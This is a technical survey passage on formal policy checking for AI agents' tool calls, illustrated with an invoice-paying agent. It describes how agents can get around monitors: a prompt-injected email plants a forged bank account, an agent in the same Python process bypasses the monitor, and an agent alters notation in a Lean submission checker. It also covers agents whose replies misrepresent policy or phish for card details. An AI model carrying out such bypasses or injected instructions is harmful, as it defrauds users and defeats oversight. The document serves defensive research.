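An agent that reads untrusted email may reveal anything it learns in a reply, so the company could send the full explanation to Alice and the audit log and give the agent only what it needs to correct the call. However, the agent has to guess more when it receives less of the explanation.

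### Does feedback help the agent recover?

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of feedback in their τ²-bench tests of LeanGuard. A bare refusal told the agent only that the call had not run, while feedback added the names of the failed rules, the supporting evidence and a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The Lean policy determines which rules failed, but nothing verifies the hint's wording. A misleading hint could waste the agent's time, but it couldn't get a forbidden call through, because the next attempt has to pass the same check.

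| Across five models | Bare refusal | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that the agent later recovered | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Refusals after which the agent repeated the same call and failed again | 30% | 22% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried the action out. Feedback increased the recovery rate, and the increase was probably not due to chance. Feedback did not make each recovery more valuable, since the share of recovered actions that belonged to tasks the agent went on to solve was about three-quarters both with and without it.

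Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with bare refusals. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, completed fewer (71.2% against 75.9%), but feedback explains little of this drop. It solved 43 tasks only in the bare-refusal runs, and in 35 of those the agent with feedback never received a refusal.

Most refused actions were never recovered, partly because many of them should not have been. Sankar and colleagues classified the 1,613 policy refusals from both set-ups by what would have fixed them:

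| What the agent needed to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Use a tool from its own interface | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the arguments | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Stop, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| Stop, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

### Repairs that come with a proof

For the 252 refusals caused by argument values, Sankar and colleagues tested whether Lean could find a correction without the model's help. The search takes up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference. If x stands for the original arguments, it looks for new arguments x′ that meet two conditions:

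```
EditOK(x, x′)  and  the policy allows the call with x′
```

`EditOK` is a formal rule that defines which edits are consistent with what the user wants. Suppose the agent asks to spend 70 units when only 40 remain in the budget. The search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Lean returns the first edit it can prove admissible, together with the proof.

The search found an admissible edit for 88 of the 252 refusals (35%). It took a median of 2 milliseconds and never more than 70. These times exclude start-up. Compiling a file of replayed decisions took 43 to 50 seconds, nearly all of it spent loading Lean and its mathematics library, so a live system would need to keep Lean running.

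The results depended heavily on the list of candidate edits. In 47 cases the list was empty. When a search failed, it showed only that Lean couldn't prove any edit on the list admissible. Most of the 88 successes also came from two kinds of edit. In 64, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

Sankar and colleagues ran the search on records of finished conversations, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same repair by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were often sensible, although agents that find the right repair may also be better at the rest of the task.

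A proof that the policy permits an edit does not establish that the user wants it. A customer may have asked for a refund to a gift card because she no longer has the card she paid with. A traveller may want to change flights only if he can use his certificate. `EditOK` is supposed to exclude unwanted edits, but whoever writes it has to anticipate them. If `EditOK` accepts any reduction in the amount, Lean can prove that the agent may pay Acme another 100 euros on an invoice already paid in full. A better rule would also cap the amount at the unpaid balance.

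Approval rules provide some protection. LeanGuard ties each approval to exact arguments, and a repaired call still has to pass the normal check, so a customer who approved the original call would have to approve the new one too. But Alice delegated the Acme payments so that she wouldn't have to approve each one. For payments like these, the company would do better to show her the proposed repair than to run it automatically.

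### Guiding the agent to the next step

Often the arguments in the agent's call are correct, but the agent has skipped a step. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent such mistakes before the agent proposes a forbidden call. A language model first converts the written policy into a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting confirmation. After each customer message, a second model, the verifier, finds the first step in the graph that the agent has not completed and prompts the agent to do it. Ordinary software stores the position in the graph, so the verifier doesn't have to keep track of it.

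Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench with a GPT-5.4 agent. They also tested PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only calls that change data and gives advice when it blocks one. These are the shares of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts:

| Domain | No guidance | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
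| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% without guidance to 62% with PolicyGuide, mostly because of the telecoms tasks. More than half of the requirements in the telecoms policy specify the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. To fix a phone problem, the agent has to diagnose it, instruct the customer and verify the result, often without changing any data itself, in which case PolicyGuard has no call to check.

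Both the graph and the separate verifier mattered. On a smaller set of 40 telecoms tasks, the agent solved 25% of them in all four attempts without guidance and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. It solved 35% when the verifier worked from the policy text instead of the graph, and 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its own instructions but no verifier.

PolicyGuide improves reliability but doesn't enforce the policy, so Alice's company would still need a reference monitor. The verifier is a language model that judges whether each step has taken place, without providing a proof. When the agent attempts an unauthorized change, the software blocks it and sends guidance, but then lets further changes through until the customer's next message. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call will succeed.

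### Asking only for the missing authority

Sometimes the call is what the user wants, but she hasn't authorized it yet. Suppose Acme sends a corrected invoice for 1,080 euros. LeanGuard's search might cut the payment to 1,000 euros and leave Acme 80 euros short. The system in *Authorization Closure Graph* (ACG; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would leave the call unchanged and prompt Alice to raise her limit for this invoice. If Acme were not on the approved list and company rules didn't let Alice make an exception, ACG would block the payment without prompting her.

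ACG records the user's permissions, evidence from trusted sources and the values that depend on them. When something changes, the system invalidates only what depended on it. In the researchers' example, a user is booking flights for two passengers and changes the second passenger's date. The system discards that passenger's old flight but keeps everything the user has approved for the first. If the new fare is $120 and the limit is $100, it shows the user the $20 excess and asks only about that limit.

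Each proposed action leads to one of three results: authorize, block or "minimal repair", which is a request for missing evidence or permission. Wang and colleagues prove that the repair contains no redundant requests. For example, if a fare quote is missing, the repair includes a request for the quote but not for the totals the system can calculate from it. This doesn't guarantee the shortest conversation, because the quote may exceed the user's limit and lead to another question.

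A call can stay within a user's limit without having her approval. For example, if she pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate, she loses $152. A proved repair can have unwanted side effects like this, which ACG can address by requiring her to approve the loss separately.

Wang and colleagues tested ACG with three models on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, and report that it made the agents' actions safer and raised their success rate with all three. ACG's decisions depend on rules that developers write for each tool, accurate evidence, and an interface that shows the user exactly what she is approving. ACG would never treat Brill's email as permission, but the email could still cause the agent to propose a payment slightly over Alice's limit. Alice would then receive a short, specific request to raise the limit for Brill, and she might approve it.

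## Who checks the proof and what must be trusted

If Alice agrees to raise her limit, a program still has to check that the agent's next call is allowed, and somebody controls the computer that runs the program. Anyone can copy a proof, so several parties can check the same one. Who checks the proof determines whose interests the check protects and whether it can stop a bad payment or only reveal it afterwards.

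| Who runs the checker | Whom it mainly protects | Can it stop the payment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, which owns the payment tool | The bank and its account holders | Yes | It depends on the company for facts such as the approved list |
| Alice's company, if it operates its own agent | The company | Yes | The bank has no evidence that the check took place |
| An outside firm that operates the agent | The firm | Yes, if the firm is honest | The firm can skip or alter the check |
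| A third-party host | Both sides of a contract | Yes, if the host holds the money or the bank password | Both sides must trust the host or verify its software |
| A later auditor | Whoever relies on the records | No | The money may be gone |

The bank can stop a payment, because no transfer happens without it. But it doesn't know which suppliers the company has approved, so it would have to accept signed statements about them. The company has that information and a strong reason to check honestly, since its own money is at stake. An outside firm that earns a commission from Acme has a reason to skip the check.

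An auditor can sometimes help undo a payment. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could set funds aside and release a refund if the payment provider's statements don't match the recorded payment instructions. This works only for failures the records reveal. The refund also moves money, so it needs the same safeguards as any other tool.

Checking a proof usually takes little computation, so several parties can check the same one. The company could check it first and explain any refusal to its agent. The bank could check it again before the transfer, and an auditor could check it a year later.

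### Verifying a distant computer

A third-party host is useful to parties who distrust each other, but only if the host runs the software they agreed on. Remote attestation lets them verify this from a distance. It typically works as follows:

1. The host's processor loads the software into a protected part of memory and calculates its hash.
2. A party to the contract sends the host a new random number, so that the host can't reuse an old answer.
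3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The chip's manufacturer has certified that key.
4. The party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published software.

Ciliberto and colleagues plan to use attestation for the Airlock, their sandbox for agents, and mention AMD's SEV-SNP as one suitable technology. Attestation could also provide the separate evidence of which instructions an agent is running on that Nelson's delegation receipts need.

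A matching hash shows which program is running, but not whether the program is correct. Somebody still has to review the source code, and everyone depends on the chip's manufacturer. Attesting the Airlock also doesn't cover the agent's language model, which often runs on another company's servers. That company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even if every tool call requires a proof. The parties therefore have to either accept that the company receives their data or run the model on a protected machine too.

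### The statement, the axioms and the checker

If the bank's checker is sound and accepts the agent's proof, the bank knows that some statement follows from some assumptions. Acceptance would mean little if the agent could choose the statement or the assumptions.

The trusted side therefore has to write the statement itself, from the policy and the call. The earlier case of agents changing the notation in a Lean submission system shows why. Lean's developers offer a program called comparator, which checks a submitted solution against a separately supplied statement and a list of permitted axioms. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this helps only if the supplied statement comes from a trusted source.

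An honest mistake in writing the statement can do as much damage. Suppose the payment tool takes amounts in euros, but the software that writes the statement reads them as cents. If the agent asks to pay 90,000, the statement describes a payment of 900 euros. The agent proves that statement, and the bank transfers 90,000 euros.

The permitted axioms need similar care, because anyone who can add a fact to the list can influence the decision. The list can stay fixed in pure mathematics, but a proof about a payment also relies on facts such as `paid(4417) = 0`, which change from call to call.

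Contradictory facts are especially dangerous. Suppose the company's ledger shows that nobody has paid invoice 4417, the bank's records show a payment of 900 euros, and both enter the proof as plain facts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could prove that it may pay anyone any amount. The operator `says` limits the damage, because statements under `Ledger says` and `Bank says` can conflict without making the monitor's own assumptions contradictory. The policy must still avoid trusting both sources on the total paid for the same invoice.

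A bug in the checker could make it accept an invalid proof. Requiring several checkers to accept the same proof reduces that risk, whereas accepting a proof that passes any one of them would give an attacker more programs to exploit. Since version 4.35, Lean has had an option to run several bundled checkers. Rocq has a separate checker written and verified in Rocq, although its correctness proof covers a formal core of Rocq's logic and rests on assumptions about that core.

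Extra checkers don't catch a wrong statement. They would all accept the proof about 900 euros in the example above. Using both Lean and Rocq would also add a risk, because somebody would have to translate the statement and show that both versions mean the same thing.

### From the checked call to the executed call

An accepted proof protects the company only if the agent has no other way to pay. In Agenra, the policy language by Shivakumar and colleagues, this depends on ordinary software. Agenra's core has proofs in Lean, but the barrier between the agent and the monitor relies on the identity of objects within a running Python program. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in the same program might therefore bypass the monitor even though the theorems still hold. The researchers also trust the Lean compiler and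 the code that passes calls between Python and Lean.

The call that runs must also be the call that passed the check. If the agent asks to pay "the invoice in this file" and edits the file after the check, the same request can produce a different payment. Proof-Carrying Contracts prevents this by limiting what a tool receives from the agent to an input fixed when the tool starts. In Agenra, the agent refers to stored results by handles, labels that always refer to the same unchangeable value. The monitor looks up the values itself, so the agent can't have one document checked and send another.

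### A forged account number

The Acme payment has this kind of weakness. The call names a supplier, an amount and an invoice, but a bank sends money to an account number.

Suppose an attacker posing as Acme sends an email with a "new bank account" number, and the agent saves it in its notes. When Acme's real invoice arrives, the agent requests the payment, and the payment tool takes the account number from those notes.

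| Fact | True? | Used in the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has delegated payments to approved suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Acme is an approved supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has paid invoice 4417 | Yes | Yes |
| The month has not ended | Yes | Yes |
| The account belongs to Acme | No | No |

The proof is valid and all its premises are true, but the attacker receives 900 euros.

Agenra can enforce a rule that the account number must match the supplier register. This stops the payment if only the agent's notes are wrong. But if a clerk has updated the register from the same email, the proof gains another true premise, `Register says account(Acme, number)`, even though the number is still the attacker's.

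*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses values that reach an agent's memory from outside. In this system, a sensitive tool accepts a value only if the user typed it or confirmed it for that tool. The confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The researchers proved in Lean that no other value can reach a sensitive tool, provided the display is accurate and the system has labelled each value's source correctly.

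In this case, Alice would see the new account number and that it came from an email. She might still confirm it, and Jiang and colleagues make clear that a trusted value can be wrong. Her confirmation also covers every later use of that number with the payment tool, whatever the purpose, so a payment meant for Brill could go to the account she confirmed for Acme. Checking whether the account belongs to Acme requires evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as a call to Acme on a phone number already on file.

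### A proof that is out of date

The second failure needs no attacker. Suppose the agent's proof is correct when the checker accepts it, but the payment runs two minutes later:

| Time | Event | Total paid on invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The checker accepts the agent's proof | 0 |
| 10:01 | A colleague of Alice's pays the invoice by hand | 900 |
| 10:02 | The agent's call runs | 1,800 |

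The proof correctly shows that the payment was permissible at 10:00. A second ledger check at 10:02 would reveal the colleague's payment, but someone could still make another payment before the transfer. As with the use-once credentials of Morgenstern and colleagues, the last check and the payment must therefore form a single step that no other change can interrupt.

The main theorem in Proof-Carrying Contracts assumes that each operation starts the moment the previous one ends. Ciliberto and colleagues estimate that the real gap is microseconds long. If that is too long to ignore, a contract can set a maximum gap and extend every tool's model to cover whatever might change during it. The agent's proof then has to allow for those changes.

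### What an execution grant binds

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, turn the single-step requirement into a specification for AI agents. The authors all work at Havenlon, a security company. Under their profile, a decision to allow a call doesn't itself give the agent any authority. It can lead to an execution grant, which permits one call once. The grant is tied to a record that identifies:

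- the exact call, including every detail that could affect the result
- the versions of the policies that applied
- the evidence, and which evidence the policies required
- other relevant circumstances, such as the ledger total
- the period in which the grant is valid
- the derivation that led to the decision.

When the agent uses the grant, the software checks that the call, policy versions, evidence and circumstances have not changed, and re-evaluates the policies at the current time. Evidence counts only if its status is "valid", so a missing, expired or contradictory record blocks the call. The software then marks the grant as used and runs the call in one uninterruptible step.

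This profile would treat the Acme call as incomplete until it included an account number. If someone changed the number after the decision, the grant would no longer match the call. But the profile would not help if the forged number was there from the start. Wu and colleagues state that the profile doesn't establish whether evidence is true, whether the agent has another route to the bank, or whether the bank carries out the call correctly.

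The profile is stricter than the conditional capabilities, or procaps, in Garg and Pfenning's file system. Suppose someone pays 50 euros towards invoice 4417 after the decision. The agent's 900 euros would bring the total to 950, still within Alice's limit, so a procap would allow the payment. An execution grant would fail because the ledger total had changed, and the agent would need a new decision.

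Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one process tried to use a grant while another revoked it, and the outcome was always consistent. All 49 other checks gave the specified results.

The test program kept its grants in memory and only simulated a transfer, which avoided the hardest part of the problem. A real transfer happens on the bank's computers, which the company can't lock together with its own database. The profile requires a single step but leaves developers to work out how. The payment ledger of Ciliberto and colleagues offers a partial solution. Each payment has an identifier, which the software reuses when it retries, and the provider treats a repeated identifier as the same payment. This prevents a double payment after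 a lost reply, but not one caused by someone paying by hand under a new identifier.

### Small errors in what a tool returned

Even a single-step check can use a slightly wrong record, because the software that passes a tool's answer to the monitor may attach an old label or a number from a few seconds ago. The system in *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) therefore allows an action only if it would be permissible for every record close to the one the monitor received. "Close" normally means that at most one category is wrong and the numbers have shifted by no more than a fixed amount.

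In one example, an agent wants to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record is labelled as a credit check, where the limit is 0.60, but it may have come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher.

| Possible error | Score | Limit | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Score too low | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
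| Wrong source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

A system that tested for a wrong category and a wrong number separately would approve this transaction. Delattre and colleagues prove that such separate checks don't combine into a guarantee against both errors at once. With these limits, the separate checks wrongly pass every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. The width of this range is the difference between the limits (here 0.08) or the possible error in the number (here 0.10), whichever is smaller.

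CAGE avoids the problem by testing the worst number for every possible category. When the policy consists of simple numerical limits, it can do this exactly in less than a microsecond. When no written policy exists, it can test a model trained on past decisions, but the guarantee then covers only the model's answers, which may not match the policy.

One test used records based on real card transactions and a policy the researchers wrote themselves. For 6,032 of the 10,000 records, the policy permitted the record as recorded but prohibited at least one nearby record. An ordinary policy engine allowed all 6,032 because it evaluates only the recorded values. A language model acting as judge allowed 92% of them. When told about the possible errors, it allowed 44% on average, but the results varied widely. The exact version of CAGE allowed none of the 6,032.

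The problem also arises under real rules. In France, the income limit for social housing varies by zone, with differences of 5,029 to 34,543 euros. Delattre and colleagues generated borderline applications and ran them through a public software version of the rules. They found 1,773 that passed separate checks on the zone and the income but failed when both could be wrong. A check of the recorded values granted all 1,773, while CAGE granted none.

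The drawback is that more decisions go to a person. On ordinary card transactions, the exact version decided 57% of cases without human review. The versions based on trained models decided between 2% and 14% of cases without review across the card data and a second dataset.

The guarantee also depends on fresh data. For records about the same card, about 5% of the errors exceeded the permitted 0.10 once the data were about 10 seconds old. As the researchers accepted older data, the share of wrongly allowed actions rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. They recommend recalculating such values at the moment of decision. Other faults, such as swapped fields, produced errors too large for CAGE to cover, so ordinary validation has to catch them. The forged account number also falls outside the guarantee, because it is a false value rather than a small error in a true one. How often such small errors affect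 deployed agents is unknown.

### Coverage, fidelity and isolation

CAGE adds a margin of error to individual records. Proof-Carrying Contracts needs a broader link between its records and the world, because the agent's proof of its obligation is about recorded states and models of tools, not the bank itself. Ciliberto and colleagues state this link as premises that somebody has to justify before the contract starts, three of which concern the system around the agent.

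Coverage means that a tool's model includes every state that can occur while the tool runs. Suppose the bank can add a fee that the model of `pay` leaves out. The agent could then prove that a payment stays within the limit even though the fee brings the total above it.

Fidelity means that the records remain a correct description of the world. For the payment ledger, the condition is a chain of inequalities for each payment:

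`amount charged ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount recorded in the ledger`

If the chain holds for every payment and the recorded amounts add up to no more than the budget, the actual charges can't exceed the budget. This remains true after the contract ends, because late charges are already in the ledger. Some providers let a charge exceed its limit by a small tolerance, and the ledger must then record the higher figure. With a 5% tolerance, for example, a 900-euro payment would count as 945 euros.

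Isolation means that the agent can affect the protected systems only through calls that the Airlock runs. Suppose the agent also has the bank password and pays a stranger directly. If the ledger doesn't change, it no longer describes the account, so fidelity fails. If the ledger changes in a way that no tool's model includes, coverage fails. The developers could add every possible direct payment to the models, but then any call might coincide with a payment that breaks the budget, so the agent could never prove that a call was safe or get any work done.

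With isolation, developers can establish coverage and fidelity by studying the tools alone, and the results apply to any agent. The company could switch its agent to a different LLM without repeating the analysis. Even an isolated agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything the agent could do there.

Different parties are in a position to guarantee different premises. For a payment, the division might look like this:

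| Condition | Who answers for it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the model of `pay` includes every possible result | The developer of the payment module | A proof about the module's code, plus the provider's specification |
| Fidelity: the software records each payment before sending it | The developer of the payment module | A proof about the code |
| Fidelity: charges never exceed the limit given | The payment provider | A contractual commitment, tests and account statements |
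| Isolation: only the Airlock can use the bank password | The Airlock's provider | A review of access rights, and attestation |

Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording these conditions in a tree that leads from the overall guarantee down to pieces of evidence. The parties can prove a condition, assign it to someone, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. They agree in advance on what happens if a condition fails. If a payment provider later changes its access rules, the tree shows which contracts need another review.

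Making someone responsible for a condition doesn't make it true. If a provider promises to refund overcharges, the company can claim compensation, but its spending may still have exceeded the budget. Similarly, a hotel's signed confirmation is evidence that the hotel confirmed the room, but the traveller still depends on the hotel to keep it free.

### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing, in three systems that already had machine-checked proofs. In these systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, several computers work together, for example to store data. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

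The bugs were at the boundaries of the verified code, in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and network. Faria (2017) quotes this account from the paper in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none.

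This is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered, but weaker evidence that proofs are the best use of a developer's time. The paper contrasts the three systems with unverified ones, which had known protocol bugs. In a reply on the same list, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods with the same resources.

In Alice's company, the software that reads the ledger, turns calls into statements and contacts the bank is the equivalent of the shim layer. The 16 bugs in three systems suggest that this software should be tested at least as thoroughly as the proof checker. Specifications need the same attention, because a specification may guarantee too little or too much. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of whether an operation runs at most once, which Alice also needs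 to know about a payment.

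## Whether the policy is the right one

A policy is a kind of specification, so it can guarantee too little even if every record is true and every call passes through a sound checker. Three gaps can separate the policy that a program enforces from what people want:

| Gap | How it could open at Alice's company |
|---|---|
| Between the written rules and the formal policy | The finance handbook limits each invoice to 1,000 euros, but the policy limits each call to 1,000 euros. |
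| Between the formal policy and the protection its authors specified | The policy limits each invoice correctly, but the company wanted no supplier to receive more than 5,000 euros a month from the agent. |
| Between that protection and what the company and other people would want | No supplier receives more than 5,000 euros a month, so a small firm that delivered goods worth 8,000 euros can't pay its staff. |

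A policy is adequate if satisfying its rules ensures the protection its authors specified. Adequacy is separate from fidelity, which concerns the recorded facts and the models of tools. A proof that a call complies with the policy can't establish either one, because it takes the formal policy as its starting point.

### From written rules to formal ones

The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that most companies keep their policies in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions. Someone has to collect these rules and translate them into a language that a program can evaluate. Language models now often do the translation, which researchers call autoformalization. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a feature that converts rules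 in ordinary language into Cedar.

A model can produce a formal rule that looks right and isn't. Suppose it has to translate the handbook's limit of 1,000 euros per invoice, and could write either of these conditions:

```
amount ≤ 1000
paid(invoice) + amount ≤ 1000
```

The company tests the result with payments of 900 and 1,100 euros on new invoices. Both conditions allow 900 and refuse 1,100, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. Only a test with two payments on the same invoice would reveal the mistake, and anyone who thinks of that test has probably noticed the problem already.

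AWS offers some help with translation for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a formal policy. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with a small set of rules and adding more after testing. If the source is narrative or legal prose, it suggests having a language model rewrite the text as clear rules first, and having a person always compare the result with the original. This rewriting is a second translation, which can introduce its own errors. Formal policies now contain references to the source document to make the comparison easier, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well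 the customer has defined the policy.

To test LeanGuard, the policy engine verified in Lean, Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft formal rules from the written policies of the τ²-bench benchmark, then corrected the drafts by hand. They formalized only the requirements that a monitor can enforce by checking tool calls. They note that LeanGuard's proofs can't catch errors or omissions in this translation.

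To find violations that the formal rules had missed, the LeanGuard evaluation used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to read each conversation and flag any call that seemed to break the original written policy. It flagged calls in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and feedback. The latter group comprised 88 conversations with 97 flagged calls. LeanGuard had allowed all 97, so in each case either the formal policy was too weak, a recorded fact was wrong, or the judge model was mistaken.

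| What the judge objected to | Flagged calls |
|---|---|
| Missing consent, although LeanGuard had a record of the customer's confirmation | 38 |
| A call that LeanGuard had allowed because of facts the judge couldn't see | 22 |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| A transfer to a human agent | 11 |
| Missing consent for an action that needed no confirmation under the formal policy | 7 |
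| A call that only read data | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

An audit of the 88 conversations found errors by both the judge and LeanGuard. For example, the judge wrongly flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming, which were correct because the simulator had reported that the customer's phone line was abroad. In a smaller group of conversations, LeanGuard had relied on a faulty record of consent, such as an approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

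The formal policy had no rule for 34 of the flagged calls. Fourteen of these concerned the order of the customer's requests, which the written policy doesn't regulate either. The other 20 may point to parts of the written policy that were lost when it was formalized. The judge's flags are weak evidence for an exact count, since the judge was also one of the models under test and graded its own conversations.

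One omission the audit found resembles a problem Alice's company could have. The written telecoms policy limits the total extra mobile data a customer may buy. The formal policy had rules for individual purchases but left out this limit.

### Ten payments of 900 euros

Suppose Brill splits a 9,000-euro order into ten invoices of 900 euros. The company's formal policy correctly limits each invoice to 1,000 euros. Alice's agent sends a valid proof with every payment, so Brill receives the full 9,000 euros in one month.

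Each proof establishes that one invoice is within 1,000 euros, so the ten proofs together establish only that the ten invoices total at most 10,000 euros. The policy doesn't limit the number of invoices, so it doesn't limit the total.

Whether the policy has failed depends on what it was for. If the company only wanted to prevent a single large mistake, the policy is adequate. If the company wanted to limit how much it could lose to one dishonest supplier, it needs another condition:

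`paid_this_month(supplier) + amount ≤ 5000`

Five payments bring Brill's total to 4,500 euros. The sixth would bring it to 5,400, so the monitor refuses it. Each proof still covers a single call, but it now also depends on what the agent has already paid that supplier. The total budget in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract works the same way. Checking calls one at a time can therefore enforce a limit on a total, as long as somebody has written that limit into the policy.

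Brill could respond by registering a second company and getting it onto the approved list. The monthly limit would then apply to each company separately. Alice's employer could add a limit on the agent's total spending, but every new limit will also stop some legitimate payments, such as the sixth invoice from a supplier that delivers every few days.

### Harm that involves no tool call

An agent can also do harm through what it writes. Sankar and colleagues looked separately at the customer-service and travel attacks whose success depended only on the text of the agent's reply. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of conversations without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. In the successful ones, agents misrepresented company policy, abused customers, or asked travellers for passport or card details on a false pretext. In the medical tests, five types of attack, including manipulated diagnoses and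 ignored allergies, still succeeded in 21.4% to 37.0% of direct attempts.

Alice's agent could do similar damage by telling her that Brill's goods have arrived when they haven't. If she believes it and pays 9,000 euros from her own account at the bank, the agent has broken no payment rule. The company specified that nobody should pay for undelivered goods, but its formal policy covers only payments that the agent requests.

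If the company turned sending a message into a tool call, the monitor could limit who receives messages or block any text that contains a card number. It still couldn't determine from the recipient and the format whether the goods had arrived. LeanGuard's policies for one of the benchmarks require an independent review before the agent publishes anything. Sankar and colleagues point out that such a review establishes only that a second party approved the text, not that the text is correct.

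### Comparing a policy with a property

Alice's company can look for some of these problems before deploying a policy. It writes down a property that the policy should guarantee, and a constraint solver searches for a case where the policy allows a call that breaks the property. When a solver checks a single request, the current state and the call are fixed, but here both are unknowns, so the answer covers every state and call that the formulas describe.

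Take the original policy and the monthly limit, with the month-end condition left out:

```
Allowed(s, call):  supplier is approved
                   and amount > 0
                   and paid(invoice) + amount ≤ 1000

Property(s):       every supplier's total this month ≤ 5000
```

The solver looks for a state *s* and a call such that

`Property(s) and Allowed(s, call) and not Property(s′)`

where *s′* is the state after the call. It might return this counterexample:

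| Unknown | Value |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Brill |
| Brill's total this month | 4,500 euros |
| Already paid on the invoice | 0 euros |
| Amount | 900 euros |
| Brill's total after the payment | 5,400 euros |

If the company adds the monthly condition to the policy and repeats the search, no values satisfy the formula. Every supplier's total is zero at the start of the month, and no allowed call can push a total from below the limit to above it. The property therefore holds after any number of calls, provided nothing else changes the totals. Ciliberto and colleagues use the same argument by induction for their contracts, but here it covers a whole policy in advance.

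A counterexample isn't always a real problem, because the solver may pick a starting state that can't occur, such as a monthly total of 4,500 euros for a supplier with no paid invoices. Someone then has to add the fact that the total is the sum of the month's payments. Alternatively, the solver can search for a sequence of calls that starts from an empty ledger. In this case it would find six payments of 900 euros. Even if no sequence of up to six calls breaks the property, a sequence of seven might.

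Sometimes the property needs to change instead of the policy. The company may look at the counterexample, realise that it often owes Acme 5,400 euros a month for daily deliveries, and raise the limit.

### Tools that check policies

AWS has used automated reasoning on access rules for more than a decade. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that AWS's IAM Access Analyzer works out who can access a customer's resources, and that another feature checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. The question of whether outsiders can read a bucket is the same for every customer, so AWS can supply the property to check and customers don't have to write their own.

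OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, includes a policy prover that verifies which permissions a policy grants. The prover uses the Z3 solver to look for common weaknesses, such as a route for data to leave the sandbox, a way to write to a web service that the agent should only be able to read, or a chain of programs that gives the agent extra privileges. These checks are useful to almost anyone, but none of them would reveal that Brill can collect 9,000 euros in ten payments.

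Companies can write their own properties for Tether, the monitor that runs shell commands to determine what they do. Sistla and colleagues call these properties invariants and prove in Lean that a policy satisfies them. One of their examples is that an agent has no network access after it reads a sensitive file.

An attempt to prove an invariant can reveal a hole in a policy. Suppose the only rule is that the agent can't upload a file labelled "secret", and Tether allows everything else. The agent could read the file that contains Alice's bank password, then type the password into a web request. The rule doesn't apply because the agent uploads no file. An attempt to prove the invariant for this policy would fail at this sequence. Sistla and colleagues' full policy has extra rules for data the agent has read and for direct network requests.

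### What Greenlight adds

AWS launched a preview of a service called Greenlight in December 2026 that applies this kind of analysis to agents' tool calls. According to Pogorelec, it works roughly as follows:

1. A team chooses the tools and network destinations that the agent may use. Greenlight denies everything else.
2. The team selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from it.
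3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict, and paths by which the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved policies to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, which enforces them.

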